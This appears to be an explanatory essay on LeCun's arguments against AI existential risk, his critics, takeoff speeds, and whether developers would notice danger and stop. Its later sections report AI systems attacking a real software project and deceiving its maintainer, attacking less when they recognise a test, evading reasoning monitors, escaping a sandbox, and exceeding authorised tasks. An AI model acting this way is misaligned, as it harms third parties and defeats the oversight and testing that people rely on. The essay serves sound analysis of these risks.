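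LeCun repeated the complaint in May 2026. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes him as describing the depressed high school students as "a small proportion". By then he was blaming the heads of AI companies, who he thinks exaggerate the power of their products, and he advised students to go to college anyway. Angelo also cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier, and links the rise partly to fears about entry-level jobs. These figures combine anger with anxiety, and they don't measure depression or isolate fear of extinction. Angelo found no research even on how the job warnings affect high school students, so LeCun's claim about their psychology still rests on anecdotes.

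### "Obvious Nonsense" and bad faith

Mowshowitz told his readers that they "can and must" recognise that LeCun was failing to make valid arguments and was acting in bad faith. Anyone can check whether the arguments are valid by reading them, but whether LeCun acted in bad faith depends on what he believed.

Mowshowitz was mostly right about the arguments. LeCun drew more from corporate law than it can support, and students' distress has no bearing on whether the danger is real. But "obvious" is too strong, because it takes some work to see why a method that controls Boeing might not control a superintelligence, and serious lawyers are now trying to salvage part of the idea.

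Mowshowitz based his charge of bad faith mainly on the weakness of LeCun's arguments, reasoning that surely nobody could think the law offered such strong protection. But LeCun had compared legal codes with machine objectives years earlier, in a friendly conversation with Fridman that began with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when there was no pause letter to oppose. He repeated the comparison to *TIME* after the exchange, so it was not just an excuse he reached for in April 2023. He also told *TIME* there was "no question" that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent. This is an admission of bias, but bias is common, and he could still have meant everything he said.

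Readers proposed other motives in the LessWrong discussion of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. One accused LeCun and Marc Andreessen, an investor on Meta's board, of waging an "infowar" against AI safety to win influence in Washington. Another answered that the two men thought the arguments for existential risk were wrong and were willing to argue the point. A third thought the accusation was mostly wrong about LeCun but didn't want to forbid such accusations, because people do sometimes wage such campaigns.

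A commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed that LeCun wasn't trying very hard because he saw himself as Yudkowsky's superior. The commenter thought LeCun would put in more effort, and become more likely to see the danger, if a ban on training larger models gained political support. Someone replied that more effort would probably just help him find cleverer reasons not to see it. LeCun has since argued the matter at length in interviews and debates without changing his mind about extinction. This fits the reply better, though it is also what one would expect if he had sound reasons all along.

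Several readers thought Mowshowitz had been uncharitable. One pointed out that LeCun had helped to invent deep learning and had at least a rough plan for making AI safe, even if his arguments were more cursory than they should have been. Another objected to how Mowshowitz read LeCun's remark about doctorates. Mowshowitz took LeCun to mean that getting research past an adviser and peer reviewers was *the* way to avoid believing false things. The reader thought LeCun might have meant only that it was *a* way, and the one he had used himself.

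The reader's version is fairer, though the remark was also a dig at Yudkowsky, who has no doctorate. LeCun made the same point without the dig in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, where he said that peer review is imperfect and feels brutal but "can stop you from fooling yourself". He said he had seen ideas in industrial laboratories rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because nobody challenged them. But in either version, a doctorate is not a good reason to trust LeCun over Yudkowsky about extinction, because Hinton and Bengio have doctorates and decades of peer-reviewed work, and they came to fear what LeCun dismisses.

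## Whether danger would be noticed and heeded in time

Mowshowitz withdrew the phrase "zero threat" after a reader complained, but he soon found better evidence for it. In his reply to Tegmark, LeCun wrote that, at worst, people would fail to find a good way to make such machines safe, and then "we won't deploy them". Mowshowitz thought this logically amounted to zero risk.

A reader agreed that the remark implied an unreasonably low estimate, but thought that "there is no threat" and "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop" were different claims. Someone who believes the second has good reason to support tests that detect danger and institutions that can slow development down, which would be useless if there were no threat. On this reading, the two sides really disagreed about how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop if they couldn't make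 a system safe, and corporate law was a side issue. The reader wanted technical experts to concentrate on the amount of warning, because few people outside the field shared LeCun's certainty that companies would stop.

When another reader had once asked LeCun this directly, he answered that his views were the same as Hinton's and Aaronson's, and the reader noted that neither of them put the threat at zero. Hinton's public warnings in May made that comparison out of date within weeks, but it suggests that LeCun was describing a danger he thought people could manage.

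To avoid deploying a dangerous system, a company has to notice the danger and then stop. Suppose it has a 90% chance of noticing and, having noticed, a 90% chance of stopping, so the chance that it does both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If ten companies build such systems independently, the chance that all ten notice and stop is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. Real companies learn from one another's mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher. But non-deployment is the worst possible outcome only if every company is certain to notice the danger and stop.

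### Turbojets and second tries

LeCun told Tegmark that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built one. In his reply, which *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces in part, he predicted that AI would become safe through "a process of iterative refinement". He said that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but would not wipe out humanity. He didn't say making AI safe would be easy, since making jetliners reliable hadn't been. He objected to people calling the problem unsolvable before anyone had a semi-credible design.

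Elsewhere on Twitter, LeCun wrote that every technology develops in the same way: engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix the problems and then deploy it more widely, at which point governments set safety standards.

The history of jetliners mostly supports him. In January 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first jetliner model in service, broke up in the air. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes without having found the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Engineers then repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it cracked, which showed that the metal was failing from fatigue. Later jets were much safer as a result. But the first repair had missed the fault, and engineers learned this only through a second crash, which aviation could recover from.

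Yudkowsky doubts that people could recover from a failure with a superintelligence. Suppose an engine has a 1% chance of failing on each flight. Over 1,000 flights, it will fail about ten times, and engineers can study each wreck. If the first failure instead ends all flying for good, the same engine has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing even 100 flights, and nobody learns anything from the failure.

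Yudkowsky also has a reason to think that tests would give less warning with AI than with engines, which have no incentive to hide their faults. A machine with the wrong objective, if it is clever enough to understand its situation, does better by behaving well while people can still correct it, so tests may not reveal the problem until it's too late to fix. LeCun's claim that a slight error does slight damage is reasonable for machines that can't anticipate what their makers will do, but Yudkowsky is worried about machines that can.

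OpenAI has since encountered a more ordinary difficulty with the aviation comparison. Companies in aviation and nuclear power prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the company treats full safety cases as a goal, because new complexity at each level of capability makes the same rigour hard to achieve. Engineers can learn a good deal about an engine at full thrust by running it at nine-tenths, whereas a model may gain an ability that its predecessor showed no sign of.

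### How fast machines could improve

LeCun's argument also depends on having time between mistakes. He called a hard takeoff, a leap to superintelligence within months, "utterly impossible". If he is right, people will probably live for years alongside machines about as capable as themselves and can observe how those machines fail.

The argument for a hard takeoff starts from the fact that AI research is intellectual work, so a capable machine could help build a better one. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, or just under two years, and the last five would arrive within about three weeks. If engineers instead needed at least three months per generation to install computers and run the training, ten generations would take 12 + 6 + 8 × 3 = 42 months, and people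 would have at least three months to examine each one.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought physical limits largely ruled out a hard takeoff. But in a tweet of 25 April 2023, reprinted in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he said "utterly impossible" was about the least "genre-savvy" thing LeCun could say, since film characters say it just before the disaster. He later argued that people should discuss how likely each scenario is, because nobody knows which will happen. One of Mowshowitz's readers reacted similarly, finding Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios crazy but giving takeoffs lasting months a probability above 10%, depending on the definition. The reader thought LeCun was implicitly rejecting those too.

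Yudkowsky had already argued about speed with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual change. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a gradual takeoff would make the danger obvious before it became overwhelming. People could test machines slightly less capable than humans and bring governments on board, though events would still be muddled and hard to control. One definition used in that debate calls a takeoff fast if the economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. Even the slower doubling would take growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has managed. In a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's forecasts, someone using this definition put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%.

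A slow takeoff could still end badly. After Aaronson answered LeCun's claim about Bengio and Hinton on Facebook, LeCun replied that "he", apparently Bengio, was worried about catastrophic disruptions of political, economic and environmental systems. LeCun doubted that he feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff (the word is a pun on Yudkowsky and the Luddites). A LessWrong reader asked what practical difference this made. Companies might bring AI into the economy step by step, each following ordinary incentives, until the combined result was a disaster nobody had intended. People might then have years of warning without ever reaching a point where stopping seemed clearly necessary.

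Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Faster coding speeds up only part of a project. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before.

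Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements seem to conflict but could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, help from AI may be keeping progress on its old trend.

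The October figures support LeCun's position, because they show no sign of a hard takeoff at a laboratory where AI already does much of the programming. Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that the process Yudkowsky worried about has begun in a weak form. Neither shows how fast that process would go once machines could do the 88% without people.

### An attack that researchers caught

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception against the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often it would do this in ordinary use.

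The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had warned in 2023 that a chatbot's understanding of ethics was no safeguard, because minds of every kind can know something without acting on it.

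LeCun could point out that people noticed the misconduct, investigated it and published the results within about three months, much as he would expect. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the same scenario. They may have improved, but the lower attack rate alone can't establish that, because they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the tests it takes to be real and never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, researchers will see attacks in 18% of them. If a later version recognises 60%, they will see attacks in only 8%, even though it is just as dangerous when it believes the situation is real.

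Mowshowitz returned to this problem in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), his review of OpenAI's safety report on two new models. He quoted the report's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results don't show whether the model has dangerous goals, but they make it harder to be confident that people "will be able to see the threat". LeCun's position depends on that confidence, because people would have to see the threat before they could decide whether to stop.

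### Companies that stopped, for a while

LeCun has better evidence than his critics expected that developers would stop when they saw danger. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), in *TIME*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and the pause covered the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason for caution, citing preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules call "Critical".

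The next month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, disliked what it found and didn't deploy it, which is very close to what LeCun told Tegmark would happen.

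The August incident fits LeCun's account less well. He assumed that a system nobody deploys can't do harm, but the system in this incident reached the outside world during a test. He also wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and such a rule would have applied too late here. OpenAI now wants safety checks before training continues.

The pauses were also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A short delay followed by an improved model is what repeated correction should look like, so this alone doesn't count against LeCun. But no one has yet seen whether a company would hold back a very profitable system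 for years if it could not fix it.

OpenAI's leaders evidently don't think one company's restraint is enough. At a staff meeting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the possibility of pausing jointly with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". If one of the ten companies in the example were perfectly reliable, the chance that all ten notice and stop would rise only from about 12% to 15%.

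Governments may not respond to a warning as worried people hope, either. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion used Covid as an example. The pandemic alarmed the world, but politicians did not even consider the measures that the contributor's friends would have taken at once. A frightening AI incident might likewise prompt a lot of activity, little of it useful.

LeCun can fairly say that all these incidents involved large language models, not the objective-driven AI he wants to build. He has long thought language models uncontrollable but too weak to threaten humanity. His critics can answer that companies are deploying language models, as Meta did while he was its chief AI scientist. If they are too weak to matter, releasing them was no great mistake, and a model that can break into computer networks is still far from one that could end humanity. But "we won't deploy them"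 was a prediction about what companies do with systems they can't make safe, and by LeCun's own account they have been deploying such systems for years.
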